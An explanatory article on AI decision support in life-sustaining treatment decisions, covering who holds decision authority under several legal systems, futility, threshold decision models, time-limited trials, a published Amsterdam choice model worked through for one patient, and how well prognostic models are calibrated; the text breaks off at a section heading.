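# AI decision support in life-threatening treatment choices, and who holds the authority to decide

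## Who decides about life-sustaining treatment, and by what standard?

AI decision support in life-threatening illness is software, usually trained on the records of earlier patients, that helps people choose whether to start, continue, change or stop treatment when the patient may die. Some systems forecast survival, while others propose a drug dose or are designed to infer what an unconscious patient would have wanted. Law and ethics already address these decisions, and people have long disagreed about them. Much of the disagreement is about life-sustaining treatment, which includes ventilation, dialysis, drugs for blood pressure and anything else without which doctors expect the patient to die. Patients in intensive care often cannot speak for themselves, so someone else has to decide whether such treatment continues, and countries differ on who that is.

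An invented case will help explain the terms. Helen Marsh is 72. Her heart stopped at home, and paramedics took about twenty minutes to restart it. She then developed pneumonia, followed by kidney failure. On her ninth day in intensive care, she depends on a ventilator, dialysis and noradrenaline, a drug that keeps her blood pressure up. She opens her eyes but does not follow instructions. The consultant in charge puts her chance of leaving hospital alive at one in ten and expects that, if she did, she would need round-the-clock care. A colleague looking at the same scans puts her chance at one in four. The team wants to stop the ventilator and keep her comfortable. Her daughter Claire, her only close relative, wants treatment to continue.

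### Deciding for someone who cannot

Marsh lacks capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular treatment decision. Capacity is specific to each decision, so a patient too drowsy to weigh up dialysis may still be able to say who should speak for her. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, estimate that a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack capacity at the time of a key decision.

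Someone, often a relative, must then act as surrogate and decide or speak for the patient. Funer and Hempeler set out the order in which medical ethics expects a surrogate to reason. The surrogate looks first to what the patient said beforehand, ideally in an advance directive, a document she made while she still had capacity, stating what treatment she would accept or who should decide for her. Without one, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, choosing as the patient would have chosen, based on her values, her past choices and things she said. If nobody knows anything useful about these, the surrogate uses best interests, the patient's overall good.

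The directive ranks first partly for its accuracy and partly because it is the patient's own decision. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, whom Funer and Hempeler follow here, regard writing a directive as an act of choice, much like making a will. In substituted judgment, someone else infers from clues what the patient would have chosen.

Marsh wrote no advance directive, and the evidence of what she would want is mixed. After visiting her brother in a nursing home, she told Claire that she would hate to end up in one. But four years ago she chose a brutal course of chemotherapy despite poor odds, and was glad afterwards that she had. Claire could weigh all this in good faith and still misjudge what Marsh would want, as surrogates do in about a third of test cases.

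Jurisdictions differ in how they combine a patient's wishes and best interests. England has a single test, best interests, which includes the patient's known wishes. In Ontario, an applicable earlier wish comes first, and the best interests test applies if there is none. In Texas, the doctor and the surrogate must base the decision on what the patient would desire, if they know it. A remark like the one about the nursing home might therefore count as an instruction in one place and as one consideration among several in another.

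Claire and the team could postpone the dispute with a time-limited trial, in which treatment continues for a set period and the team then reassesses it against agreed signs of progress. For Marsh, that might mean seven more days, in which the team watches whether she needs less noradrenaline and whether she squeezes a hand on request once the sedatives have cleared. The trial gives the team information and Claire time, but it doesn't settle the decision. If Marsh squeezes a hand on day six but still needs dialysis, somebody still has to judge whether that is enough progress to continue treatment.

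### Futility

Suppose the consultant tells Claire that further ventilation is futile. "Futile" has at least two meanings, which Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) call quantitative and qualitative in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

In the quantitative sense, a treatment is futile when its benefit is too unlikely or too small. Someone has to choose the cut-off and the outcome it applies to. Prince and colleagues mention cut-offs of 1 per cent, 0.1 per cent and 0.01 per cent and call them arbitrary, since a patient may reasonably take a very small chance when the alternative is certain death. Marsh has a one in ten chance of leaving hospital alive, but her chance of full recovery may be well under one in a hundred. Whether her treatment counts as futile under a 1 per cent cut-off can therefore depend on which outcome the doctor thinks worth having, which is not a purely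 medical judgement.

Treatment is futile in the qualitative sense when it may well work, but someone judges the resulting life not worthwhile. Prince and colleagues give the example of bowel surgery on a permanently unconscious patient, which can succeed without restoring any awareness. Calling treatment futile in this sense is openly a value judgment, and people dispute who should make it and how bad a life has to be before others may decline to prolong it.

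Prince and colleagues report that doctors sometimes use the word more loosely, telling families that treatment is futile when the real reason is that it costs too much or ties up scarce resources. That is rationing. It may be defensible, but it needs a different argument, because Claire could reasonably respond differently to "nothing will help her" than to "someone else needs the bed."

Some hospitals have stopped trying to define the term and let a committee decide each case. Critics reply that this moves the decision from one group of doctors to another, usually with no outside review. Prince and colleagues do not choose a definition either. They accept that doctors and patients can reasonably pursue different aims, but this does not settle who decides when those aims conflict.

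### Who has the last word

The table gives the position if Claire wants to continue and the doctors want to stop.

| Place | Who settles it |
|---|---|
| Ontario | Claire, unless a tribunal replaces her decision |
| England and Wales | A court decides what is in Marsh's best interests, but cannot make a doctor treat her (the Supreme Court is to review the duty to go to court) |
| Texas | The doctors, if a hospital committee agrees and no other provider takes her within 25 days |
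| Netherlands | The doctors, if they judge the treatment medically pointless |
| Typical US state | Usually Claire in practice, or a court if either side sues |

Ontario's rule comes from the Supreme Court of Canada's decision in *Cuthbertson v. Rasouli* (2013). Hassan Rasouli had been unconscious and on life support since October 2010. His doctors saw no realistic hope of recovery and wanted to withdraw life support, but his wife refused. The doctors argued that they did not need consent to withdraw treatment of no medical benefit. Five of the seven judges disagreed, holding that withdrawing life support in these circumstances counts as treatment under Ontario's Health Care Consent Act and therefore requires consent. Doctors who think a surrogate has decided wrongly must go to the Consent and Capacity Board, a specialised tribunal, which can substitute its own decision for the surrogate's.

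The two dissenting judges read the Act as protecting a patient's right to refuse treatment, but not a right to demand it. A comment in the Alberta Law Review, also titled *Cuthbertson v. Rasouli*, likewise argues that the Act does not entitle patients to life support outside the standard of care, and warns of consequences for resource allocation. Prince and colleagues present the consent rule as Canada's, but the ruling interprets an Ontario statute.

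In England and Wales, Claire would have no right to decide unless her mother had formally given it to her. Doctors and family can agree on what is in the patient's best interests and act on it. In *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier*, decided in early 2026, the Court of Appeal held that a hospital may not avoid the best-interests test by calling its refusal to treat a clinical decision. The patient, Robert Barnor, was 68 and had depended on dialysis since a stroke. Christian Concern, a campaign group that backs the family, reports in *Hospital broke the law in withdrawing life-sustaining treatment* (2026) that the hospital stopped the dialysis on 11 February over the family's objections and without asking a court.

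Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?* quotes Lord Justice Baker's answer: "There is no carve out for 'clinical decisions'." According to the Medical Futility Blog's (2026) summary of the rule, if discussion and mediation fail, the dispute belongs in the Court of Protection, the court for adults who lack capacity.

But the same judgment has a limit, because the Court of Protection cannot compel a doctor to give treatment that the doctor considers clinically inappropriate. Capsticks' *Clinical decisions versus best interests* sets this point beside the "no carve out" passage. Even if a judge found that ventilation was in Marsh's best interests, her doctors could still decline to provide it. The finding would presumably put pressure on the hospital to look for a willing team elsewhere.

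The law may also change soon. Christian Concern's *Supreme Court to hear landmark NHS end-of-life case* reports that both sides have permission to appeal, with a hearing expected in January 2027. The hospital trust wants to overturn the duty to go to court. The family wants the Supreme Court to rule that judges should have ordered dialysis in the meantime. Evangelicals Now's *Court questions* (2026) notes that the Court of Appeal declined to do so.

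Texas gives doctors much more authority. The Texas Legislature's *Health and Safety Code* lets the attending physician, the doctor in charge of the patient's care, refuse a surrogate's request for life-sustaining treatment as medically inappropriate. An ethics or medical committee, on which that physician may not sit, then reviews the refusal while treatment continues. The committee must agree with the refusal, although Prince and colleagues describe only a duty to consult it. If it agrees, the hospital must try to transfer the patient, and after 25 days the doctors no longer have to provide the treatment, though in most circumstances they must continue giving food and fluids by tube. Under this procedure, a judge does not review whether the committee was right, and can extend the period only after finding a reasonable expectation that a willing doctor or hospital will be found.

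In 2023, the Texas Legislature extended the period from 10 days to 25 and the family's notice of the committee meeting from 48 hours to seven days. It also delayed the start of the period when a tracheostomy (a breathing tube through the neck) or a surgically placed feeding tube would make another hospital more likely to accept the patient, and it barred the committee from making any judgment about the patient's quality of life.

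That prohibition would matter to Marsh, because her consultant's main reason is the life of total dependence he foresees. The committee would have to reason from other factors, such as whether ventilation prolongs the natural process of dying, or whether it causes severe physical pain that its benefit does not outweigh. Under the statute, a decision on those grounds does not count as a judgment on quality of life. Yet weighing pain against the benefit of staying alive requires some view of what staying alive is worth to her. The 2023 text therefore narrows the qualitative sense of futility but does not remove it.

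WTOP News' *A Houston drowning tests whether Texas law gives the right to deny* (2026) describes a more recent Texas case in which parents sued to stop a hospital from testing their two-year-old for brain death. The suit does not change the committee procedure, but it has prompted talk of new legislation.

Under Dutch law, doctors decide whether to stop medically pointless treatment. They must inform and consult the patient's representative but do not need consent, and a family that objects has to go to court. Most American states rank the possible surrogates by statute, roughly as Texas does, and many allow a doctor to decline care that is medically ineffective. Few combine a fixed deadline with legal immunity, as Texas does. A hospital that stops treatment over a surrogate's objection therefore takes a legal risk, and many prefer to continue it. The American Medical Association's recommended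 process, as Prince and colleagues outline it, starts with negotiation, moves to an ethics committee and then to transfer, and ends in stopping treatment if all else fails. This professional guidance does not give a hospital the protection of a statute.

### The work inside a decision

A treatment decision involves three tasks, regardless of who has final authority: predicting what will happen under each option, judging how good or bad those outcomes would be for the patient and sometimes for other people who need the same bed, and deciding what the team will do.

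People move from one task to the next without noticing. When the consultant says "she won't recover", Claire may hear a forecast, though the sentence also contains a view about which recoveries count. Separating the tasks shows what kind of disagreement they have. If Claire thinks her mother's chances are one in two, better evidence might help them agree. If she accepts that the chances are one in ten but thinks they are worth taking, better forecasting won't help. Prince and colleagues, who are hopeful about AI in these disputes, concede that although machine learning can improve the estimate of benefit, it cannot determine how little benefit is too little.

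Settling the decision is a separate task, because the person who does it may have neither forecast the outcome nor worked out what the patient values. A judge in the Court of Protection gets the forecast from doctors and learns the patient's values from people who knew him.

### Right, influence and answerability

Decision authority is the recognised right to decide what is done. Different people often hold that right, influence the decision, and answer for it afterwards, though everyday talk of "who's in charge" mixes the three together.

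Friends and relatives in an English court can influence the decision about a patient's treatment but have no right to make it. Promoting Open Justice in the Court of Protection's *Supporting lay participants in a Serious Medical Treatment case before Henke J* (2026) describes a hearing in which those closest to a patient gave evidence of his wishes, beliefs, feelings and values. The judge made the decision, but the observer thought this evidence was essential to getting it right.

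The right to decide can also come with little accountability. In Texas a doctor who follows the committee procedure faces no civil or criminal liability and no professional discipline for refusing treatment. In Ontario a doctor is not legally at fault for obeying the Board, even if the doctor believes that continued treatment harms the patient. Arrangements within a hospital can also reduce accountability. In the Barnor case, according to Christian Concern, a clinical adviser told the hospital trust to record refusals of treatment as a whole team's decision "so that no single individual finds themselves responsible for a decision". The quotation comes from one side of a bitter dispute, but the temptation to spread responsibility in this way is easy to recognise.

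A right may also come too late to be of use. The Court of Appeal confirmed that a court should assess Barnor's best interests, but he died on the morning of 27 February 2026, before any judge could do so, according to Solicitors Journal's *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier*. Whoever controls treatment during a dispute can end up deciding the case. That explains why so much of the Texas statute concerns notices and deadlines, and why the Barnor family's appeal is about interim treatment.

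An AI system has no recognised right to make treatment decisions and cannot be held responsible for them, though it can greatly influence them. How the law assigns liability among the people involved is a separate matter. Prince and colleagues want AI to remain an aid, with final responsibility resting on "doctors or courts". This is a clear safeguard against handing decisions to software, but requiring a human to decide does not establish which human has the authority. Their wording leaves out Claire, who in Ontario would hold the right to decide unless the Board overruled her.

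### Informing, judging and directing

How much influence a system has depends partly on what people ask it to do.

In an informing role, the system supplies facts or forecasts without appraising the options or indicating whether a given chance of survival is enough. On Marsh's ninth day, a screen might show that she has a 14 per cent chance of being alive in 90 days, with a range from 6 to 27 per cent, and list the readings that lowered the estimate. Prince and colleagues cite models that forecast death within 30 days, 90 days and a year for patients on ventilators.

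A system in a judging role appraises the options, or a decision that people propose, and leaves the choice to them. Suppose the team enters its plan to stop Marsh's ventilator today. The system flags that the plan rests on an examination done before the sedatives had cleared and doesn't account for the chemotherapy she once chose, and it rates a seven-day trial as better supported. The team and Claire may disagree with all of that. One model proposed by Prince and colleagues would also have a judging role, using surveys of the local community to assess whether a family's request falls within reasonable disagreement.

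In a directive role, the system orders one course of action or carries it out itself. It might issue "Withdraw ventilation" as the day's order, which staff must follow unless they file a written objection. Or it might lower Marsh's noradrenaline through a pump without waiting for a nurse.

The same software can play different roles under different hospital rules. Funer and Hempeler recount a 2014 proposal by Annette Rid and David Wendler for a patient preference predictor, a model that infers an incapacitated patient's likely choice from what similar people prefer. Rid and Wendler imagined three uses for it. In the first, clinicians and surrogates treat the prediction as an aid to discussion, so it only informs the decision. In the second, they must follow it unless there are compelling reasons to think it contradicts the patient's values, which is close to directing the decision. In the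 third, the prediction is a weak default that guides the decision unless the surrogate objects. This last use is hard to classify because the prediction favors a particular course, but the surrogate can stop it just by objecting, provided they feel able to.

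## How are incomplete and unpredictable factors weighed?

The people deciding about Marsh must choose even though they have two different forecasts, one in ten and one in four, and two conflicting clues to her wishes. Decision theory has a formula for combining an uncertain forecast with an uncertain view of what the outcome is worth. Few doctors use it at the bedside, but it helps show which uncertainties could change the decision.

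### A threshold for continuing

The formula was originally a way to work out how sure a doctor must be that a patient has a disease before treating it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces the formula to the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Treatment brings a net benefit B to a patient who has the disease and a net harm H to one who does not. The doctor should treat when the chance of disease is above 1/(1 + B/H), or H/(B + H).

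To apply this to life-sustaining treatment, let p be the chance of an acceptable recovery, B the worth of that recovery to the patient, and H the burden of continuing if the recovery never comes. That burden includes pain, lost sleep, lost privacy and delirium, which develops in about one in four intensive care patients (Rußwurm, 2025, *Time-Limited Trials in Intensive Care Medicine*). If stopping now counts as zero, continuing is worth pB − (1 − p)H on average, which is positive when p exceeds H/(B + H).

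Suppose Marsh's two doctors compromise on a 20 per cent chance that the patient will leave hospital alive, and that this counts as an acceptable recovery. If H is 1, B is how many times the good of recovery outweighs the burden of failed treatment. Someone who puts B at 10 gets a threshold of 1/11, or 9 per cent, and should continue treatment. Someone who puts B at 2 gets a threshold of 1/3, or 33 per cent, and should stop. They reach opposite decisions from the same forecast because they weigh recovery against that burden differently, and neither is mistaken about the medicine.

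We can also work backwards from the chance of survival to find how large B must be to justify continuing. At a chance of one in five, continuing is right if B is above 4. At the consultant's one in ten, B has to be above 9, and at his colleague's one in four, above 3. The doctors' disagreement about the scans therefore matters only if the patient's B is between 3 and 9. Claire only needs to judge whether her mother's B would be above or below the threshold, not its exact value. If Marsh would find a life of total dependence worse than death, B is negative and no chance of survival is high enough.

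Someone still has to supply B and H. *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Barnes and colleagues, 2011) proposes estimating them from anticipated regret when patients are choosing between further treatment and hospice care. On two scales from 0 to 100, the patient rates how much she would regret continuing needless treatment and how much she would regret entering a hospice when treatment was still worthwhile. A patient who answers 50 and 25 would regret needless treatment twice as much as entering a hospice too early. The formula then favours hospice once her chance of dying within six months reaches 33 per cent.

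Tsalatsanis and colleagues estimated that chance with SUPPORT, a survival model from a large American study of seriously ill patients. An earlier controlled trial had found that giving doctors SUPPORT's forecasts did not improve end-of-life care. Tsalatsanis and colleagues suspected this was partly because nobody had connected the forecasts to a decision. They built a prototype website to make that connection, and said it still needed a randomised trial.

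Marsh cannot mark the scales, but the method lets a relative or a doctor do it. Claire might answer 20 and 80, which raises the threshold for stopping to an 80 per cent chance of death. Those answers could be the ones her mother would give, or they could come from Claire's own dread of having agreed to stop, and the formula produces the same threshold in either case.

The same harm can also be counted twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that this can happen when the outcome that treatment should prevent also defines the disease, so that one harm enters both the probability and the value. The consultant could make a similar mistake with Marsh. If he counts only an independent life as an acceptable recovery, he has already lowered p to allow for dependence, and he should not lower B for it as well.

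The value of p also depends on the treatment plan, not only on the patient. Vergano, Craxì and colleagues (2026) stress in *Sliding doors at the bedside* that a prognosis is conditional. Marsh's chance with full treatment differs from her chance if the team has already ruled out restarting her heart, so a forecast should come with the plan it assumes.

### What a week of waiting is worth

So far the choice has been between stopping treatment today and continuing to the end whatever happens. A time-limited trial adds a third option, in which the team continues treatment for a set period and then decides again using whatever it has learned.

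For a person who puts B at 2, continuing is worth 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, so stopping, which is worth 0, is better. Suppose that a week's trial would reveal for certain whether Marsh will recover, but would add 0.1 in burden. There is a one in five chance that the trial shows she will recover, in which case the team continues and she gains 2. Otherwise the team stops. The average is 0.4, minus 0.1 for the week's burden, which leaves 0.3. The trial is therefore better than stopping immediately, even though it doesn't change her chance of recovery.

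No real trial reveals the outcome for certain. The table repeats the calculations for less reliable trials, again with invented figures. "Right four times in five" means the signs at the end of the week are correct for 80 per cent of the patients who would recover and for 80 per cent of those who would not.

| Option, with p = 0.2 and H = 1 | Value if B = 2 | Value if B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 0 | 0 |
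| Continue to the end | −0.4 | 1.2 |
| Trial with perfect signs | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Trial with signs right four times in five | 0.06 | 1.34 |
| Trial with signs right three times in four | 0 | 1.2 |

If the signs of progress are right three times in four, a time-limited trial is worth no more to either person than the best choice available on the first day. The trial's value therefore depends on how reliable those signs are, and a team that agrees to "give it a week" without naming any has mostly delayed the decision.

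Waiting also stops being worthwhile when the odds are very low or very high. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for diagnostic tests. Without testing, the doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat above the upper one. The test is worth doing only between them. For the person with B at 2 and a perfect trial, the thresholds are 5 and 90 per cent. The range is narrower for a worse trial.

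These sums put everything on one scale, so enough good from one patient's recovery can cancel any amount of suffering from another's failed treatment. They also obscure the difference between wrongly stopping treatment and wrongly continuing it. If twenty of a hundred patients like Marsh would recover, and the signs are right four times in five, the team will misread four of the twenty and stop treatment, and those four will die. Nobody will find out that they would have lived. If the team wrongly continues, it can reconsider a week later, though the patient will have borne another week's burden. This difference is a good reason to wait when the signs are unclear, and Rußwurm too is most worried about a mistaken prognosis when the decision is irreversible. But it can't justify waiting forever, since some doubt always remains and the patient who bears the burden often cannot object.

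Rußwurm's review found studies suggesting that four days is long enough for patients with advanced solid tumours and six for another group of cancer patients. In patients over 80, prognosis became more certain until day seven but not after that, and about 30 per cent of the uncertainty remained. Most experts suggest roughly a week, though Rußwurm found no strong evidence for any particular length.

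Patients could die if a time-limited trial of intensive care is too short. In *Time-Limited Trials of Intensive Care for Critically Ill Patients With Cancer*, Shrime, Ferket and colleagues simulated trials of different lengths using the records of 920 patients treated in Boston between 2001 and 2007. Among the less severely ill, 48 per cent survived 30 days with a three-day trial, 61 per cent with an eight-day trial and 75 per cent with no limit. Among the sickest, survival was below 10 per cent whatever the length. The main simulation moved every patient still in intensive care to comfort care on the last day of the trial, including those who were improving. It therefore exaggerates the danger of a properly run trial, but it does show the effect of ending intensive care on a set date regardless of the patient's progress.

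There is little evidence from real wards. In *Evaluation of Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses*, Chang, Neville and colleagues compared patients before and after three Californian hospitals trained their staff to run such trials. Rußwurm reports that the average stay in intensive care fell from 8.7 days to 7.4 and the share of patients who had invasive procedures fell from 86 to 73 per cent, while deaths stayed at 58 per cent. Chang and colleagues concluded that the trials had identified the patients who would not benefit from more treatment. That may be right, but the study had only 209 patients, about a hundred in each group, and could easily have missed a real change of ten percentage points in deaths. The PAIR Center at the University of Pennsylvania is now observing how five hospitals run these trials.

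A time-limited trial also divides the decision between people. In *Defining the Time-limited Trial for Patients with Critical Illness*, Kruser, Ashana and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people with relevant experience, most of them North American doctors, who should set its terms. On a scale from 1 (clinicians alone) to 9 (the patient or surrogate alone), respondents gave average scores of 2.9 for the signs of progress, 3.8 for the length of the trial and 6.3 for what counts as an acceptable recovery. In the formula's terms, they would have clinicians choose how to find out about p and give the family more say over B.

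Kruser and colleagues also want families to be able to decline the trial or ask to extend it. In one study they cite, clinicians saw families who asked for an extension as an obstacle. If the consultant tells Claire on day seven that she "agreed" to stop, he has turned a plan for learning more into a commitment she may not have known she was making.

### How Amsterdam doctors weigh the factors

The threshold formula describes how people ought to choose. Djulbegovic and colleagues concede that its thresholds often look implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. Doctors asked to explain a hard decision may not know how much each factor counted, but researchers can infer the weights from choices. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between fixed options in a series of invented cases, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature of the cases influenced their choices.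 Economists developed the method to predict what consumers would buy.

In *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026) applied this technology to the decision that Marsh's doctors face. They invited 75 intensive care specialists and doctors training in the specialty at two Amsterdam hospitals, and 36 completed the experiment. For each of 25 invented patients, each participant chose whether to continue treatment, continue with a one-week trial, or withdraw treatment.

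Six intensivists worked with specialists in choice experiments to draw up the list of factors. A pilot presented each patient as a short story, but after feedback from the doctors the researchers replaced the story with a form of twelve entries. Five entries cover the patient's age, frailty, prior life expectancy, present suffering and whether she is getting worse or merely failing to improve. One gives the expected further stay in intensive care, and five give the expected lasting damage to the heart, lungs, kidneys, brain and gut. The last, "patient or family values", records whether the expected physical disabilities are possibly acceptable or most likely unacceptable. The researchers used software to choose combinations that kept the factors from rising and falling together, so that they could separate the effect of age, for example, from that of frailty.

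The researchers then fitted a multinomial logit, a standard model for choices among several options, which gives each option a score. Withdrawal always scores 0, while the other two start from a constant and gain or lose points for each factor. The model turns the scores into shares by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of all three. The whole system consists of 26 numbers, which anyone can check by hand.

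Age, the patient's or family's values, expected heart and lung damage, and frailty had the most influence. Expected length of stay made no detectable difference, although doctors had asked for it to be included. Thoral and colleagues had expected frailty to matter more relative to age than it did. The two hospitals did not differ significantly. Fellows gave frailty much more weight than intensivists did, but this comparison is unreliable because there were only ten fellows.

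Thoral and colleagues call the model's fit good, and it is by the usual standard for such models. Their published figures imply that it gave a typical probability of about 45 per cent to the option a doctor chose, compared with 33 per cent for a random guess. The model captures a pattern in how these doctors decide, but it leaves out much of what influenced them in a given case.

The finished system is a web page where a doctor enters the twelve factors for a real patient and sees the percentage of peers the model expects to choose each option. Colours show how strongly each factor pushes the prediction towards continuing or withdrawing treatment. In the published example, the model expects 9 per cent of intensivists to continue. The page gives no advice, but a doctor who plans to continue might not read that figure as neutral information.

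### One patient, worked through

The following case, which Thoral and colleagues do not report, uses the published weights to illustrate what the system does with a single patient. The patient is 70 and was slightly frail on admission. Before this illness, her life expectancy was more than five years. She is not improving. Her doctors expect slight limits from heart disease (New York Heart Association [NYHA] class II) and moderate lung damage. Every other factor is at its lowest level, including values, where the lowest level means that the expected disabilities are "possibly acceptable".

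| Factor | Points for continuing | Points for a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7.28 | 3.55 |
| No improvement, rather than deterioration | +1.25 | +0.282 |
| Age 70, two steps above 40 | −3.70 | −1.942 |
| Frailty score 3–4 | −1.08 | −0.320 |
| Life expectancy over five years, two steps up | +0.974 | +0.682 |
| Heart limitation, NYHA II | −0.849 | −0.218 |
| Moderate lung damage | −1.33 | −0.396 |
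| Total | 2.545 | 1.638 |

Raising e to the power of 2.545, 1.638 and 0 gives 12.74, 5.14 and 1. Dividing each result by their total gives shares of 67 per cent for continuing, 27 per cent for a trial and 5 per cent for withdrawing. The next table shows how changing one or two entries affects the shares.

| Patient | Continue | Trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 67% | 27% | 5% |
| Disabilities "most likely unacceptable" | 22% | 33% | 45% |
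| Disabilities "possibly acceptable", but severe neurological disability expected | 44% | 43% | 14% |
| Disabilities "most likely unacceptable", and aged 40 | 76% | 20% | 4% |

Changing the one entry on values makes withdrawing treatment the most popular choice. This change lowers support for continuing treatment by as many points as about 27 extra years of age would. Expected severe neurological disability, which at its worst means being bedridden and needing constant care, affects the doctors' choices much less. Thoral and colleagues suggest that intensivists may rely on the patient's representative to say whether such an outcome is acceptable.

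The last row is more troubling. The patient would most likely find her disabilities unacceptable, yet the model predicts that three-quarters of the doctors would continue treatment because she is 40. This can happen because the model adds up points, so enough points for youth will outweigh any entry on values. No one has checked whether these doctors would choose that way for that patient, and "most likely unacceptable" is not a refusal. Still, the model treats the patient's wishes as one consideration in a doctor's decision, whereas under Ontario's rule youth could not outweigh an applicable earlier wish.

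### How far the percentages can be trusted

The figure of 67 per cent is an estimate rather than a head count, and none of the 36 doctors need have seen this patient. Some of the estimate's inputs are imprecise. For example, an estimated 22 per cent would continue treatment when the disabilities are unacceptable, but that share runs from about 10 to about 40 per cent if the weight on values moves across its published 95 per cent range and every other weight stays fixed. Thoral and colleagues' description of the screen mentions percentages and colours but no margin of error.

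The model also assumes that each step on a scale counts the same, so going from 40 to 55 matters as much as going from 70 to 85. Thoral and colleagues report in their supplement that this assumption failed tests for age, life expectancy, lung damage and kidney damage. They kept the assumption because it makes the system easier to understand. Three of those four factors contribute points in the worked case.

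It's also unclear what a split among the doctors means. The model uses a single set of weights for everyone, so 67 per cent could mean either that two-thirds of doctors would always continue treating this patient, or that each doctor is undecided and would continue two times in three. A consultant would want to know whether colleagues firmly disagree or are all unsure.

Thoral and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The patients were hypothetical and had no diagnosis. All the doctors came from two large hospitals in one city, working under Dutch law. Each case described a patient at a single moment, whereas real teams watch a patient over days and reconsider the decision after talking to the family. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, finds repeated reassessment more reliable than a single prediction. A team could re-enter the patient's details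 every day, but the weights would still come from doctors who judged each case only once.

The system may also strengthen the majority view. If most doctors weigh age heavily and their colleagues come to see that as the norm, the next generation may weigh it more heavily still, without anyone having argued that it should count so much. Thoral and colleagues say that showing percentages instead of a recommendation partly reduces this risk, but they did not test this. They also note that in similar experiments members of the public chose withdrawal more often than doctors and nurses did, and they recommend checking the model with the public and with patient groups.

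Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Four of the eleven authors own, co-founded or work for Councyl, the company that developed the technology. The article discloses this, and the data and code are public, so others can repeat the analysis. Nobody has yet published a test of whether doctors who use this system make better decisions about real patients, or a definition of what "better" would mean here.

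### Factors that are not on the list

Much of what people would tell the team about Marsh has no place on the form. The entry on values has only two settings, and her remark about the nursing home suggests one while her choice of chemotherapy suggests the other. Whoever fills in the form has to decide which to give more weight, and in the worked case that choice alone moves withdrawal from 5 to 45 per cent. That person therefore makes the most contestable judgement in the case before the calculation begins, probably without Claire.

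The form also puts the patient's values and the family's in the same box. Claire's own wish to continue is evidence of what Marsh would accept only so far as Claire knows her mother.

Thoral and colleagues list other influences that they left out: religious belief, earlier family meetings, local policy, staffing, pressure on beds and a doctor's experience of being sued. Not all of these should be added. A patient's religion may be central to what she would have chosen. A doctor's fear of a lawsuit probably affects treatment, and a model trained on real decisions would learn it, but few people would want the model's advice to pass that fear on to other doctors. Pressure on beds belongs in a separate argument about rationing. Before adding a factor to such a model, someone has to decide whether it should count, and no record of past choices can settle that. Thoral and colleagues partly accept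 this point when they say that the system cannot explain why doctors found a criterion relevant.

In a points model, any factor without an entry has a weight of zero. Researchers could add entries, but each one needs more cases and more doctors, and some considerations are too rare ever to get a reliable weight. A promise Marsh made to a dying husband, for example, might matter enormously to her but appear in no other case. The threshold formula, by contrast, can include any factor, because a promise or a belief changes B or H, but it doesn't help anyone decide by how much.

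Some considerations rule out an option instead of counting for or against it. If Marsh had signed a valid refusal of ventilation, her doctors should treat ventilation as ruled out, however good her kidneys are. Religious prohibitions can work the same way for the person who holds them. A system that only adds and subtracts will misrepresent such considerations no matter how many entries it has, so people need to apply them before looking at any score.

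People can weigh an unlisted factor by comparing it with a listed one. In the worked case, 67 per cent of doctors favour continuing for the 70-year-old patient and 27 per cent favour a trial. If she were 85 and nothing else changed, each option would have about 40 per cent support. A team that knows something the form omits could ask whether it counts against continuing as much as fifteen more years of age would. If it clearly counts for less, continuing remains the most popular choice. If it might count for more, the percentages are no longer much use for this patient, and the team has to argue the case with whoever knows her.

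## Can a forecast of death or recovery be trusted?

The threshold formula requires an estimate of the chance of recovery, and on the Amsterdam form the doctor estimates how much lasting damage to expect. Marsh's two doctors already disagree about her chances, and a hospital with a prediction model could add a third figure. How much weight that figure deserves depends on how researchers tested the model and on what happened to the patients in its training data.

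### Ranking patients and getting the percentage right

A mortality or recovery model takes entries such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and returns the probability of an outcome by a given time, such as survival to 90 days. *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care* distinguishes two ways such a model can fail. A model with poor discrimination does not separate patients who die from those who survive, while one with poor calibration gives percentages that don't match how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20 per cent chance of survival will survive.

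The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. If a programmer halved every patient's forecast chance of survival, the AUROC would stay the same, but the percentages would be badly wrong. Conversely, a model that gives every patient the ward's average death rate is calibrated on that ward but cannot distinguish between patients.

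Calibration matters more than discrimination when a doctor quotes a percentage to a family or compares it with a threshold. Yet most published tests of intensive care scores report only discrimination, according to *Prognosis Prediction in Adult Intensive Care*. Researchers who do check calibration usually divide the number of observed deaths by the number predicted. In a regional registry in Poland, this ratio was 0.93 for APACHE II, a long-established severity score, which had predicted 47 per cent mortality. But a ratio near 1 can hide large errors. If a score predicts 10 deaths among 100 milder cases and 90 among 100 severe ones, and the true figures are 30 and 70, the ratio is exactly 1 even though three times as many severe patients survived as predicted.

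A 20 per cent chance of survival describes a group, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Of 100 patients with the same entries as Marsh, about 20 will survive, but Claire cannot learn from the figure whether her mother is one of them. The group also depends on which entries the model uses. Suppose a second model adds the brain scan and splits those 100 patients into 50 with a bad scan, of whom 5 survive, and 50 with a better one, of whom 15 survive. It gives Marsh a 10 per cent or 30 per cent chance, depending on her scan. Both models are calibrated, yet they give her different chances. The second is more useful because it separates patients whom the first groups together.

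### How accurate current models are

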